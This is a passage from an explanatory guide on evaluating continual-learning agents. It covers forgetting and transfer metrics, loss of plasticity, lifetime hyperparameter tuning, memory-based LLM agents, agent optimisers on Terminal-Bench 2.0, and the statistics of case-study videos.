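A = [p(N, 1) + p(N, 2) + … + p(N, N)] / N,

which here is (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.85) / 3, or about 0.68.

Forgetting compares the score on a task just after the agent learned it with the score at the end:

F(j) = max(p(j, j) − p(N, j), 0).

The agent has lost 0.40 on task 1 and 0.10 on task 2, so its mean forgetting is 0.25. Task 3 is excluded because no training came after it. A related measure, backward transfer, is the average change in score on the earlier tasks, here −0.25. The two measures can also differ in size. If later training had raised task 1 by 0.10 and lowered task 2 by 0.10, backward transfer would be 0, but mean forgetting would be 0.05, because forgetting counts gains as zero.

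Measured forgetting also depends on which earlier score the final score is compared with. Suppose an agent's score on task 1 is 0.50 at first, rises to 0.90 while the agent trains on task 2, and drops back to 0.50 during task 3. Comparing the first and final scores shows no forgetting, although the agent has lost 0.40 from its peak. Some benchmarks therefore compare the final score with the best earlier score.

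Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks help the agent learn a later one. The evaluator tests the agent regularly while it trains on the new task and averages the scores to get L. A fresh agent that trains on the new task alone gives the corresponding average B. Forward transfer is then

T = (L − B) / (1 − B).

If our agent averages 0.70 while it trains on task 3 and a fresh agent averages 0.50, forward transfer is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Earlier learning has closed 40 per cent of the gap between the fresh agent and one with a perfect score throughout. A negative value means earlier learning slowed the agent down. The formula magnifies small differences on easy tasks. For example, an average of 0.80 against a fresh agent's 0.90 gives −1. Readers cannot calculate forward transfer from the table, because an agent may reach 0.85 quickly or slowly. Some papers instead use the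 term for the score on a task before any training on it, so readers should check which measure a developer means.

### Why an agent with no forgetting may not be learning

Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on the first of three tasks and then stops learning. If it scores 0.10 on each of the other two, its scores will be the same at the end of the run, so its forgetting is zero. Its low average score of 0.37 shows that it failed to learn the later tasks.

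But the average does not always show that an agent has stopped learning. If tasks 2 and 3 resemble task 1, the frozen agent might score 0.75 on each without any training. Its average would be 0.80, well above the 0.68 of the agent that kept learning, and its forward transfer would be 0.50 against a fresh agent that averages 0.50. The frozen agent would seem to be the better continual learner on all three measures. An evaluator can check for this by freezing a copy of the agent after the first task and testing the copy on all the others. If the copy does as well as the original, the sequence does not require continual learning.

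Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, give real figures for several kinds of learner. Their own method, AMSC, never changes the weights of its main network. For each task it learns a mask, which switches some of the weights off, and it builds new masks partly from those of similar earlier tasks. The table shows average scores during training:

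| Method | Decision-tree tasks | Grid-navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from scratch on each task | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| AMSC | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Neither method had any measured forgetting, so reporting only that figure would make them look equally good. Another method, which retrains on stored experience, averaged 0.96 on the decision-tree tasks, slightly more than AMSC. But its forgetting was 0.54, which means it lost much of what it had learned even though it learned new tasks very well.

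Tests at the end of each task can also miss a temporary drop in performance. In the three-task example, the score on task 1 might have fallen to 0.10 early in training on task 2 and then recovered to 0.60. Such a dip, which researchers call the stability gap, may not matter in a game, but a warehouse robot that briefly forgets how to avoid people is dangerous even if it recovers by the next test.

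### Loss of plasticity

An agent may also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it first in image recognition, where an experimenter controls exactly which images the network receives.

In their Continual ImageNet test, each task is to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The network trains on 1,200 pictures, takes a test on 200 others and goes on to a new pair. The tasks do not get harder, so falling scores mean that the network is learning less well. With standard training, networks got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which can only weight the pixels and add them up. The decline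 occurred at every learning rate the team tried. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.)

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 100 classes of picture, adding five at a time. They kept training it on the old classes too, so forgetting played no part. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The old network was more accurate at first, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to lose plasticity, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the fresh network's. An evaluator who had stopped at 30 classes would have seen only the benefit of earlier learning.

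Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every two million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, the ant improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

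The collapse under constant friction is the more surprising result, because the environment had not changed. Even in a fixed environment, a reinforcement-learning agent's data changes, because as its behaviour changes, it reaches different situations and has to learn from them. A developer who stopped after three million steps would have reported the ant's best performance and seen no sign of the later collapse.

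### Continual backpropagation

A neural network is made of units that each combine their inputs into one number and pass it on through weighted connections. During the ant experiment, most units in the PPO network became dormant, so less and less of the network could contribute to new learning. Training starts from varied random weights, and Dohare and colleagues argue that standard training gradually removes this variety.

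Their remedy, continual backpropagation, restores it. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight should change. The new version makes the usual changes and also replaces a few of the least useful units. It estimates a unit's usefulness u from its output h and its outgoing weights w, updating the estimate at every step:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|.

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step. If its usefulness stays low, the algorithm gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb the network at first. Zero outgoing weights also mean that the new unit initially contributes nothing, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is rare. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced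 about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and did best on Continual ImageNet. The ant with constant friction kept improving for all 50 million steps. In the ant experiments, the team combined the method with a small penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), because without it the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

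The *Nature* paper concludes that sustained learning requires a random component, but its results only partly support this. A network trained with L2 regularisation alone, which adds no randomness, kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet. The ant experiments support the conclusion more strongly, because L2 regularisation alone made the weights too small for the ant to settle on good behaviour.

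Continual backpropagation also addresses only part of continual learning. Meinert and colleagues point out that it has no explicit means of keeping abilities the agent is not currently using. A unit that matters only for an earlier task may look useless now, and the algorithm may replace it.

Later researchers have had to adapt the method. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to robots whose networks use units with outputs between −1 and 1. Such a unit can get stuck near one extreme, where it hardly responds to its inputs. The original formula would still rate it as useful because its output is large, so the paper changes the formula to favour units that can still respond. The method has also failed to make PPO a strong player in a version of the online game Agar.io built for continual learning, although a weak score in a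 hard game can have causes other than loss of plasticity.

To test for loss of plasticity, an evaluator can introduce new tasks of similar difficulty at later and later stages and compare the agent with a fresh one each time. Meinert and colleagues describe such a test of CLEAR, a method that trains on both stored and new experience. CLEAR learned a new task at about the same rate however late the task appeared, but the test covered only a few kinds of task.

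An agent can learn slowly because it rarely finds informative experience, even if its network has kept its plasticity. A corridor robot that has always found its charger on the right may rarely go left, so it may take a long time to find a charger placed there, even if its network could learn the new route at once. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that in reinforcement learning, the ability to learn is hard to separate from the ability to find informative experience. One way to separate them would be to train the old network and a fresh one on the same recorded experience.

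### Labels, boundaries, resets and storage

Many tests give the agent help it would not have in practice, such as a label telling it which task it is doing. A corridor robot with the labels "charger left" and "charger right" could store a separate policy for each and never confuse them. Pan and colleagues consider tests without labels particularly relevant to real applications, where an agent often has to infer from its observations that the task has changed.

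Without task labels, a low score is harder to interpret. Suppose the robot learns to go right, then left, and the evaluator moves the charger back to the right. The robot starts on plain floor, which looks the same in both tasks, and walks left. It may have forgotten the old policy, or it may still have it and not know that it applies. If it switches back after one failed attempt, while an untrained robot needs hundreds, the first robot had not forgotten the policy.

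*Task-agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* argues that on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents without task labels may do just as well as agents with them, because they can infer the task from a few observations. But an evaluator also has to check whether training used information about the task that the agent doesn't get when it acts. Meinert and colleagues examined one such agent, 3RL. It receives no labels when it acts, but its training keeps experience from the current task separate from older experience, which requires knowing when the task has changed.

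A learning system that is told when each task ends can use that signal to protect what it has just learned. AMSC, for example, freezes each mask when a task ends and never changes it afterward, so its lack of forgetting follows largely from its design and from being given the task boundaries. In Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues reset the network's final layer at every change of task, which they acknowledge gives the system privileged information. Standard training lost plasticity despite this help, which strengthens their main finding. The resets also make the success of continual backpropagation on that test somewhat less impressive, though the team did not use them in its other experiments.

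Resetting the environment can help the agent even more. The simulated ant returns to a standard position at the start of each episode, whereas a real robot that falls on its back may stay there. Resets also restore used-up resources, undo damage and let the agent practise the same situation repeatedly. Meinert and colleagues sensibly object only to resets that restore something or give the learner information, since merely dividing the record of one long run into "episodes" makes no difference to the agent.

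An agent with unlimited storage could avoid forgetting by keeping all its past experience and training a separate network for every task, but it would need more memory and computation with each new task. AMSC has a milder version of this problem because it adds a mask for each task. Pan and colleagues report that the field has no standard measure of such growth. A developer should at least state how much memory and computation the agent used after the first task and after the last, and compare the agent with rivals that had the same amount.

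### Settings tuned on the whole lifetime

A learning algorithm also has hyperparameters, which are settings its designer chooses in advance. They include the learning rate and the share of moves the agent makes at random to explore. DQN, the deep Q-network algorithm that Witty and colleagues used to train their Amidar player, has more than 14 hyperparameters.

Researchers usually try many hyperparameter combinations over the full length of an experiment and report results for the best one. On Atari games, for instance, they may try each combination for 200 million frames and then report results over the same number of frames. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, call this lifetime tuning. It in effect lets the designer see the agent's whole future before choosing how it will learn, which would be impossible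 for an agent about to start running a water-treatment plant.

One proposal is to tune hyperparameters on only an early part of the agent's life. If the experiment lasts n steps, the designer may try each combination of hyperparameters for the first k per cent of those steps. The designer then fixes the best combination and runs new agents with it for all n steps. The right k depends on the problem, but it should let the designer see only some of the changes the agent will face.

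One of the tests in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a simple game called Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a small board to catch falling balls. A random player catches 20 per cent of them. Every 10,000 steps, the software swaps two entries in the agent's observation, so the agent has to relearn part of what it sees. The agents played for 10 million steps, and one per cent of that, or 100,000 steps, was available for tuning. Each combination of settings was therefore tested on about ten of the 1,000 or so swaps before the full run.

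*Tuning for the Unknown* (2024) reports that DQN remained stable when tuned on its whole lifetime. When tuned on only one per cent of that lifetime, it did as well or better at first, but its performance collapsed soon after the first 100,000 steps. The same happened when DQN had to balance a pole on a moving cart, a problem in which nothing changes. In another experiment, a different algorithm controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of its life and run for the second. After being tuned briefly on walking, the algorithm learned almost nothing about running.

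The settings Mesbahi and colleagues selected suggest why. In Catch, tuning on one per cent of the agent's lifetime led to a learning rate of 0.001, ten times higher than tuning on the whole lifetime did. On the pole task, it led to an agent that made one per cent of its moves at random instead of ten per cent. Large updates and little exploration produce fast early progress, which is all that a short tuning period can measure. When the team gave DQN a longer tuning period, its performance over the whole lifetime improved.

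Several algorithms with simple remedies for loss of plasticity did well under the same restriction, which suggests that the experiment does not merely penalise poor settings. In Catch, all but one of the remedies in the study did well. The successful ones included a penalty for moving far from the starting weights and PT-DQN, which combines a network that changes slowly with one that adapts quickly. In the published version, Mesbahi and colleagues conclude that lifetime tuning hides such differences between algorithms. All the algorithms succeeded equally with lifetime tuning, but those designed for continual learning did better when tuning was limited.

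No remedy was best on every problem. Keeping the weights close to their starting values helped most in Jelly Bean World, a large grid world where the rewards for some objects swap every 150,000 steps, but it made the four-legged robot perform worse. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer of a network, worked consistently well on the pole task but failed in Jelly Bean World. It also failed in Catch under two of the team's three rules for choosing settings. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made loss of plasticity worse, while *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* calls layer normalisation an effective remedy. These findings may all be correct for the problems they cover, so a remedy that worked on one problem may not work on another.

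Continual backpropagation also benefited from lifetime tuning, because Dohare and colleagues chose its settings for Continual ImageNet by average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. The result shows that good settings exist, but not that a designer could have found them from the first 50 tasks. Their evidence against standard training does not have this weakness, because standard training lost plasticity at every learning rate they tested. Lifetime tuning therefore does not always rescue a standard algorithm, although it did in the experiments of Mesbahi and colleagues.

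### One uninterrupted lifetime

In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues described what a test would look like without any of this help. Their first condition is a single uninterrupted lifetime. The agent receives no task labels and no announced boundaries, no reset undoes the consequences of its actions, and it keeps learning throughout. The learning may change its weights, its memory or both, so an agent with fixed weights and an external memory could qualify. The full list has ten desirable properties:

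| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted learning | Learning through one lifetime without labels, boundaries or resets |
| Stability and plasticity | Keeping useful abilities while remaining able to learn, revise and relearn |
| Limited capacity | Staying within stated limits on storage, network size and computation |
| Adaptive computation | Using little computation on simple problems and more on complex ones |
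| Active sensing | Choosing what to observe and how closely |
| Long memory | Recalling old information when it matters and linking actions to much later consequences |
| Learning without reward | Gaining knowledge and skills before any reward depends on them |
| World model | Predicting the effects of possible actions and how uncertain the predictions are |
| Trade-offs | Weighing delays, risks and competing goals |
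| Planning | Building large plans from smaller ones and pursuing several at once |

Meinert and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no published evaluation shows all ten in one agent. Results from separate tests of different agents cannot show this. One agent may remember well and another may plan well, but an agent that tries to do both within a fixed memory may do neither well.

The statement still allows for agents that learn continually. Meinert and colleagues say that an agent might do so without all ten properties, and that having all ten would not prove that it does. Several of the properties, such as planning, seem to be things people want from intelligent agents in general. An agent can also meet the first condition in a narrow test. In Jelly Bean World, PT-DQN learned through unannounced changes of reward within one run, with no labels or resets.

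Five of the paper's nine authors work for FractalBrain, a London company in this field, and the paper proposes its own benchmark. They may therefore have an interest in setting a target that existing agents miss. They call the list opinionated and their review selective. But their statement about published evaluations is easy to test, because a single counterexample would refute it.

### The case for simpler sequences

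Simpler tests can isolate causes in a way that one long run cannot. Suppose a household robot's performance falls in its eighth month. It may have forgotten something or lost plasticity, but it may also have broken a tool it needs or met a harder set of chores. If all of these happen in the same month, evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which one caused the fall.

Dohare and colleagues could rule out such explanations one at a time. Continual ImageNet kept the difficulty constant, training on the old classes ruled out forgetting, and keeping friction constant ruled out changes in the environment. They could also repeat each experiment at least 30 times. Meinert and colleagues accept that such simplifications make controlled study practical. If a method fails even with labels and resets, it has a problem its designers can investigate. If it succeeds, they still need to test it without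 that help before claiming it will keep learning in use.

An evaluator can build some of the same controls into a long run. For example, a developer might claim that a simulated warehouse robot will keep learning for a year. The developer chooses the settings during the first two weeks and then leaves them alone. Once a month, the evaluator copies the robot's software and tests only the copy, so the original continues without a reset. The copy is tested on old jobs, to measure forgetting, and on an unfamiliar job, to see how fast it learns. The evaluator gives the same tests to a version frozen after the first two weeks and to a fresh robot. If the frozen version does as well as the copy, learning through the year added nothing. If the fresh robot learns the unfamiliar job faster than the copy, the original may be losing plasticity.

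## Testing agents that learn by storing memories

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but an agent built on the model can carry experience from one task to the next by saving text. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. After each case, it may save a record of what it tried and the result. It may also save a note, such as "refunds over £50 need a manager's approval", or a reusable procedure, such as a short program that looks up an order and checks it against the limit. When a new case arrives, software searches the saved entries and copies those that seem relevant into the model's context. This form of in-context adaptation can last for months because the entries remain after each session ends.

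Developers often test such a memory by asking the agent questions about its contents. But the refund agent may state the limit correctly when asked and still approve a £70 refund by itself. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents act on what they have stored. In the hardest version of the test, a user tells the agent a fact in one task, changes it in a later task, and then makes a request that requires the newest value. Without a memory, the agent never succeeded. With a memory that retrieves entries by similarity of meaning, the newest value reached the agent's context in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The search could return the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better.

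### Four gates between a record and a result

In October 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, proposed judging a memory by whether it improves later actions. They describe four gates that a stored experience has to pass:

| Gate | What has to happen | How the refund agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The record stays in the store | A clean-up deletes the note about the limit |
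| Access | The search finds the record when it matters | The search returns notes about deliveries instead |
| Utilisation | The agent takes the record into account | The agent reads the limit and ignores it |
| Effect | The result improves | The agent applies the limit to an exchange, which needs no approval, and delays the customer |

A recall test covers only the first two gates, storage and search, while the 25 failures in Mishra and Mishra's test came at the third, use. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the least reliable gate limits the final result, so improving an earlier one may achieve little. Suppose that 90 per cent of records survive, the search finds 80 per cent of those, and the agent uses half of what the search finds, always with a good result. Stored experience then helps in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36 per cent of cases. Perfect storage would raise this to 40 per cent, and perfect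 use to 72 per cent. Improving one gate can also make another less reliable, because a store that keeps more records gives the search more wrong entries to choose from.

*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kind of memories added to an agent's store matters more than the number. In travel-planning tests, the researchers added memories while keeping the request, the correct memory and the right answer the same. Neutral additions had little effect, but repeated records of an old preference, or entries that contradicted the current one, made the agent much less likely to adopt a valid update. Sometimes the additions pushed the correct memory out of the search results, and sometimes the agent received it but still followed another entry. An evaluator who adds only neutral memories will therefore miss the most damaging interference.

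### Retention, adaptation and transfer

Li and colleagues would credit an agent with continual learning only if it shows three things. The first is retention, meaning that the agent keeps its advantage over a copy without the experience as time passes and new records arrive. If the refund agent beats the copy by 12 percentage points just after learning the shop's rules, and by 3 points after another month and 500 cases, it has retained a quarter of its gain. The early measurement is essential because a final advantage of zero could mean that the agent lost what it had learned or that it never learned anything.

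Adaptation means adjusting to a change without losing knowledge that is still correct. If the shop raises its limit to £80, an evaluator can count how many cases pass before the agent responds and how many more pass before its success rate recovers, and check that it still handles unrelated rules correctly. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a change like this in one of its tests. An agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and earns more reward for making fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the software renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

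Transfer means that experience with some tasks helps with others. If an agent has stored memories of refund cases, repeating one of those cases gives the weakest evidence of transfer, since the agent may just copy its previous answer. A new refund case is a better test, and a warranty claim with a similar approval process is better still. For either of these tests, the evaluator has to keep the answers and any near-copies of the test cases out of the agent's memory.

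### Separating experience from extra text and computation

The basic measurement comes from a reset control:

ΔP = P(with memory) − P(after reset).

A memory also gives the model more text to read and often more steps in which to reason. Either could change the score whatever the stored entries contain, so Li and colleagues ask for comparisons with equal context and computation. The following success rates are invented:

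| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Memory intact | 62% |
| Memory reset | 50% |
| Memory reset, with equal extra context and computation | 58% |

Only 4 points of the 12-point difference measured with the plain reset are attributable to the stored experience, because the agent gains the other 8 from extra text and computation alone.

Even those 4 points could be due to chance. If the evaluator runs 100 separate tasks in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 7 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,200 tasks per condition, though fewer may be enough if every condition uses the same tasks.

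In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) compared stored memories with irrelevant text of matching length, using GPT-4o-mini to drive a simulated car that had to merge into traffic. The car avoided a collision in 51 per cent of 100 test episodes without memory, 66 and 67 per cent with two kinds of memory, and 80 per cent with the irrelevant text. An evaluator who only erased the memories and retested the car would have credited them with a gain of about 15 points that the car could achieve without any relevant experience.

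Different versions of the irrelevant text gave rates from 59 to 80 per cent, so an evaluator should try several. Caution may explain much of the variation, since a single instruction to drive cautiously raised the rate to 98 per cent, and so did a simple program that always slowed down. Counting only collisions does not show whether a car has learned to merge or has just become slow.

Jia and Li also tested memories built from ten different sets of eight practice episodes, and the first set was the best of the ten. Each kind of memory beat the agent without memory on only one of the ten sets, and on average it lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 points. These results come from one simulator and an old, small model, so they are weak evidence about driving agents in general. But they show that testing memory with only one set of experiences can lead to the wrong conclusion, much as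 using a single training seed can.

### When more experience makes an agent worse

Li and colleagues' experiments test only parts of their proposed protocol. Several of the experiments measure how well a model answers questions about long conversations, which they themselves argue is evidence of recall rather than learning. They also propose a scaling law that relates performance to experience, storage and computation, but many of the curves that illustrate it come from formulas with chosen values rather than from measurements of agents.

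One experiment compared an agent with its memory to the same agent after a reset. The agent used Mem0, a program that extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later, and answered the same 50 questions at several stages. Compared with the reset agent, memory raised the score by 7.1 points after 64 training dialogues, but lowered it by 10.4 points after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. When the team pooled these results with a second set of runs, the early gain shrank to 3.2 points, but the loss after 256 dialogues was still 11.6. The memory store was less than half full, so the agent had not run out of space.

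That experiment leaves open whether the stored entries misled the agent or the extra text merely distracted it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, came closer to separating these explanations. They gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to a set of ARC puzzles and had it write general lessons from them, which it kept revising as it went through the puzzles again. They then tested it on the same puzzles. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, its average success rate was:

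| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% |
| After one round of lessons | 55.1% |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% |

The first figure may be slightly too high, because the team selected puzzles that the model had solved without memory. This selection cannot explain the fall from 55.1 to 38.5 per cent, since the model had a memory in both cases. Context length does not explain the fall either, because padding the context to about 790,000 tokens in a separate check changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

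The damage came mainly from rewriting stored lessons. In a related experiment, the agent scored 43.2 per cent when it revised its lessons in place and 76.6 per cent when it kept the original solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that revisions merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A refund agent might similarly shorten "refunds over £50 need approval" to "refunds need approval".

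Agents can finish with better scores with memory than without it, even if their scores decline along the way. When Zhang and colleagues let four newer models manage their own memories, all four improved and then declined, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished at 48 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without memory. Some decline is to be expected when researchers measure from the highest score in a run, because that score is partly luck.

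Asawa and colleagues also found that agents did well when they kept their history unedited. Across six kinds of work, the best agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. With experience, it closed 25.4 per cent of the gap between its score without memory and the maximum. The same model with a notepad that it edited itself closed 18.2 per cent. Because the notepad agent started from a low score, its final scores were still barely better than those of GPT-5.4 without memory. A developer should therefore report an agent's final score as well as its gain.

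### Do improvements accumulate on Terminal-Bench 2.0?

An agent can also store what it has learned in the instructions and code of its scaffold. An optimiser is a program that runs the agent on tasks, analyses its failures and edits the scaffold. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi asked in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026) whether an optimiser can improve an agent a second time without undoing the first improvement.

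Wang and colleagues used hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs that software can check. All agents used GPT-5.5 with fixed weights. In the first phase, each optimiser had 200 practice runs on 12 tasks. The resulting agent was tested on those 12 tasks, then on all 22 tasks, including ten new ones. In the second phase, the optimiser had another 200 runs on all 22 tasks before a final test. In every test, the agent had two trials per task.

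GEPA, the first of the three optimisers, edited only the agent's instructions, and Meta Harness edited its code. RELAI-VCL could edit both, and it rejected any edit that broke something the agent could already do. The pass rates were:

| Agent | 12 practised tasks | All 22 tasks, before the second phase | All 22 tasks, after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
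| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL's gains accumulated, because its agent did well when the new tasks were introduced and then improved again. GEPA's agent did worse than the original agent on the wider set of tasks before recovering, and Meta Harness's agent got worse in the second phase. All three researchers work for RELAI.ai, which developed RELAI-VCL, but they have released the agents so that others can repeat the tests.

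The middle column only partly measures transfer, because 12 of the 22 tasks were not new. Results for the ten new tasks can be worked out by converting the percentages into trials. RELAI-VCL's agent passed 32 of 44 trials overall and 19 of 24 on the practised tasks, which leaves 13 of 20 on the new ones. By the same calculation, Meta Harness's agent passed 14 of 20, the original agent 10 and GEPA's 7. RELAI-VCL's lead in the middle column therefore comes entirely from tasks it had already practised.

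Two trials give very little information about how well an agent does on a single task. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail both trials one time in four and pass both equally often, so its result can go from two failures to two successes without any change in the agent. Pooling the tasks helps, but each score is still based on only 24 or 44 trials. If we treat the trials as independent, the standard error of the difference between two agents on all 22 tasks is 9 or 10 percentage points.

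RELAI-VCL improved by two trials out of 44 in the second phase and finished two ahead of GEPA. Either difference could easily be chance, and Meta Harness's fall of four trials could be too. RELAI-VCL's final lead of nine trials over the original agent is better evidence that its optimisation helped, but by then it had practised on every task in the test. Under Bjarnason and colleagues' formula, reliably detecting a difference as small as two in 44 could take more than 60 trials per task.

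Both GEPA's pass rates and its instructions are evidence that it overfitted. The instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second, and much of the new text consisted of lessons for particular named practice tasks. These lessons may be useless on other tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against breaking existing abilities. But RELAI-VCL could edit more parts of the agent than its rivals could, and its agent ran extra checks before marking a task as finished, so either difference might explain the result. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to run RELAI-VCL with and without the rule, repeat the whole optimisation several times, and test each resulting agent on tasks that no optimiser had used.

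## What a case study of behaviour can show

Developers often support their claims with case studies, which are detailed descriptions of one or a few episodes, usually with video. Readers can find a vivid episode more persuasive than a table of results, so an evaluator needs to know how strongly it supports the claim.

### Three episodes from XLand

Stooke and colleagues describe three episodes in which the final XLand agent of 2021 faced an unfamiliar task. In the first, the agent could earn reward in any of three ways, two of which were putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. At the start, the pyramid and the floor were in view, but the sphere was behind the agent. The agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the floor. After about two and a half seconds, it saw the sphere and took the pyramid there instead.

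In the second episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but no ramp led up to it. The software that generated the training worlds could not produce a world like this. The agent moved around and then began throwing objects about. About five seconds in, a slab landed with one side resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

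The third task was a puzzle with three cubes in a large open room. The black and yellow cubes both had to be near the purple one but not near each other, so the solution was a row with purple in the middle. Each of the three relations can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Only one wins, and only a tiny share of the cubes' possible positions produces it. The agent repeatedly brought the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it reached a winning arrangement, looked at it and stopped. It received no reward signal, so stopping there suggests that it could tell when it had met the goal.

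Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing in the ramp episode, both more modest than the deliberate tool use it resembles. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may just have had a habit of disturbing things when it was stuck. In either case, the slab landed in a useful place by luck, and the agent's achievement was to take advantage of it. But if the agent often froze objects it had just thrown, freezing the slab was partly luck too.

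In its announcement, DeepMind described "glimpses of tool use" and showed several more videos of the same task, in which agents used the objects in different ways to reach the pyramid. It said that such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. The success was therefore not a single fluke, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives the number of attempts, so "consistently" could mean one time in five or nine times in ten.

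### The failures beside the successes

The agent earned some reward on 36 of the 42 hand-authored tasks. Three of the six failures required it to move a co-player, either by leading a follower to a particular floor or by herding another player towards a set of objects. Two others required it to use objects as tools. In one, it fell into a wide gap in the floor with no way out, though it had reached an object across a narrower gap. The other required it to use objects to reach a higher floor. That description would also fit the ramp episode, so readers cannot tell why the agent managed one climb but not the other.

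The agent's failure to build several ramps in a row is consistent with it throwing objects until one landed well. If 30 per cent of attempts produced a lucky landing, a task that needed three of them would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time. But a second ramp is also harder to build than the first, because a frozen object stays in place for only five seconds and the agent may have to carry another object up with it. An agent that understood ramps might still fail.

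The failures with co-players show more about the limits of the agent's experimentation. To lead a co-player, it would have had to try different movements and watch how the other player responded. It did not do this, although it had rearranged cubes for most of a minute in the puzzle. It learned to lead a follower only through finetuning.

### How much one success proves

A genuine success proves that the agent can do something under the conditions of that episode. It does not show how often the agent would do it again, what caused the behaviour, or whether the agent would do anything similar elsewhere.

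Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to run an agent once, and it succeeds. The standard 95 per cent interval for a success rate, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes low rates at which a result this good would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time. With one attempt, the chance of success is the success rate itself, so the interval runs from 2.5 per cent to 100 per cent. If the agent succeeds on all of n attempts, the lower limit is

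0.025^(1/n),

which is 48 per cent for five attempts, 69 per cent for ten and 83 per cent for 20. The same reasoning applies to failures. An agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 31 per cent, so a statement that it "never" manages a task needs a count as well.

This calculation assumes that nobody chose the episode because it was a success. If an agent succeeds at a rate p, the chance that n recorded attempts contain at least one success is

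1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. A team that records 100 attempts and publishes the best one will therefore usually have an impressive video of something its agent almost never does. One success in a single attempt would put the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate at 2.5 per cent, but that limit is not valid for a video selected this way, because the team would probably have had a success to publish even at a rate of 2 per cent.

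The same video of a success could come from an agent that succeeded in two attempts out of 100 or from one that succeeded in 60. Publishing the count shows which. With two successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 0.2 to 7 per cent, and with 60 it is 50 to 70 per cent. Selection can also happen across tasks. People who watch an agent play 42 tasks and look for anything clever have many more chances to be impressed than people who look for one behaviour they named beforehand.

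### Clever Hans, Washoe and Nim

Repeating a test shows how often a behaviour occurs, but it may show nothing about the cause. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out correct answers to sums with a hoof. The horse was following a cue from its trainer, who unknowingly breathed out at the moment it should respond, rather than doing arithmetic. Further demonstrations would have gone just as well, because the trainer would have given the cue every time. Testing whether the horse could add required a questioner who did not know the answer.

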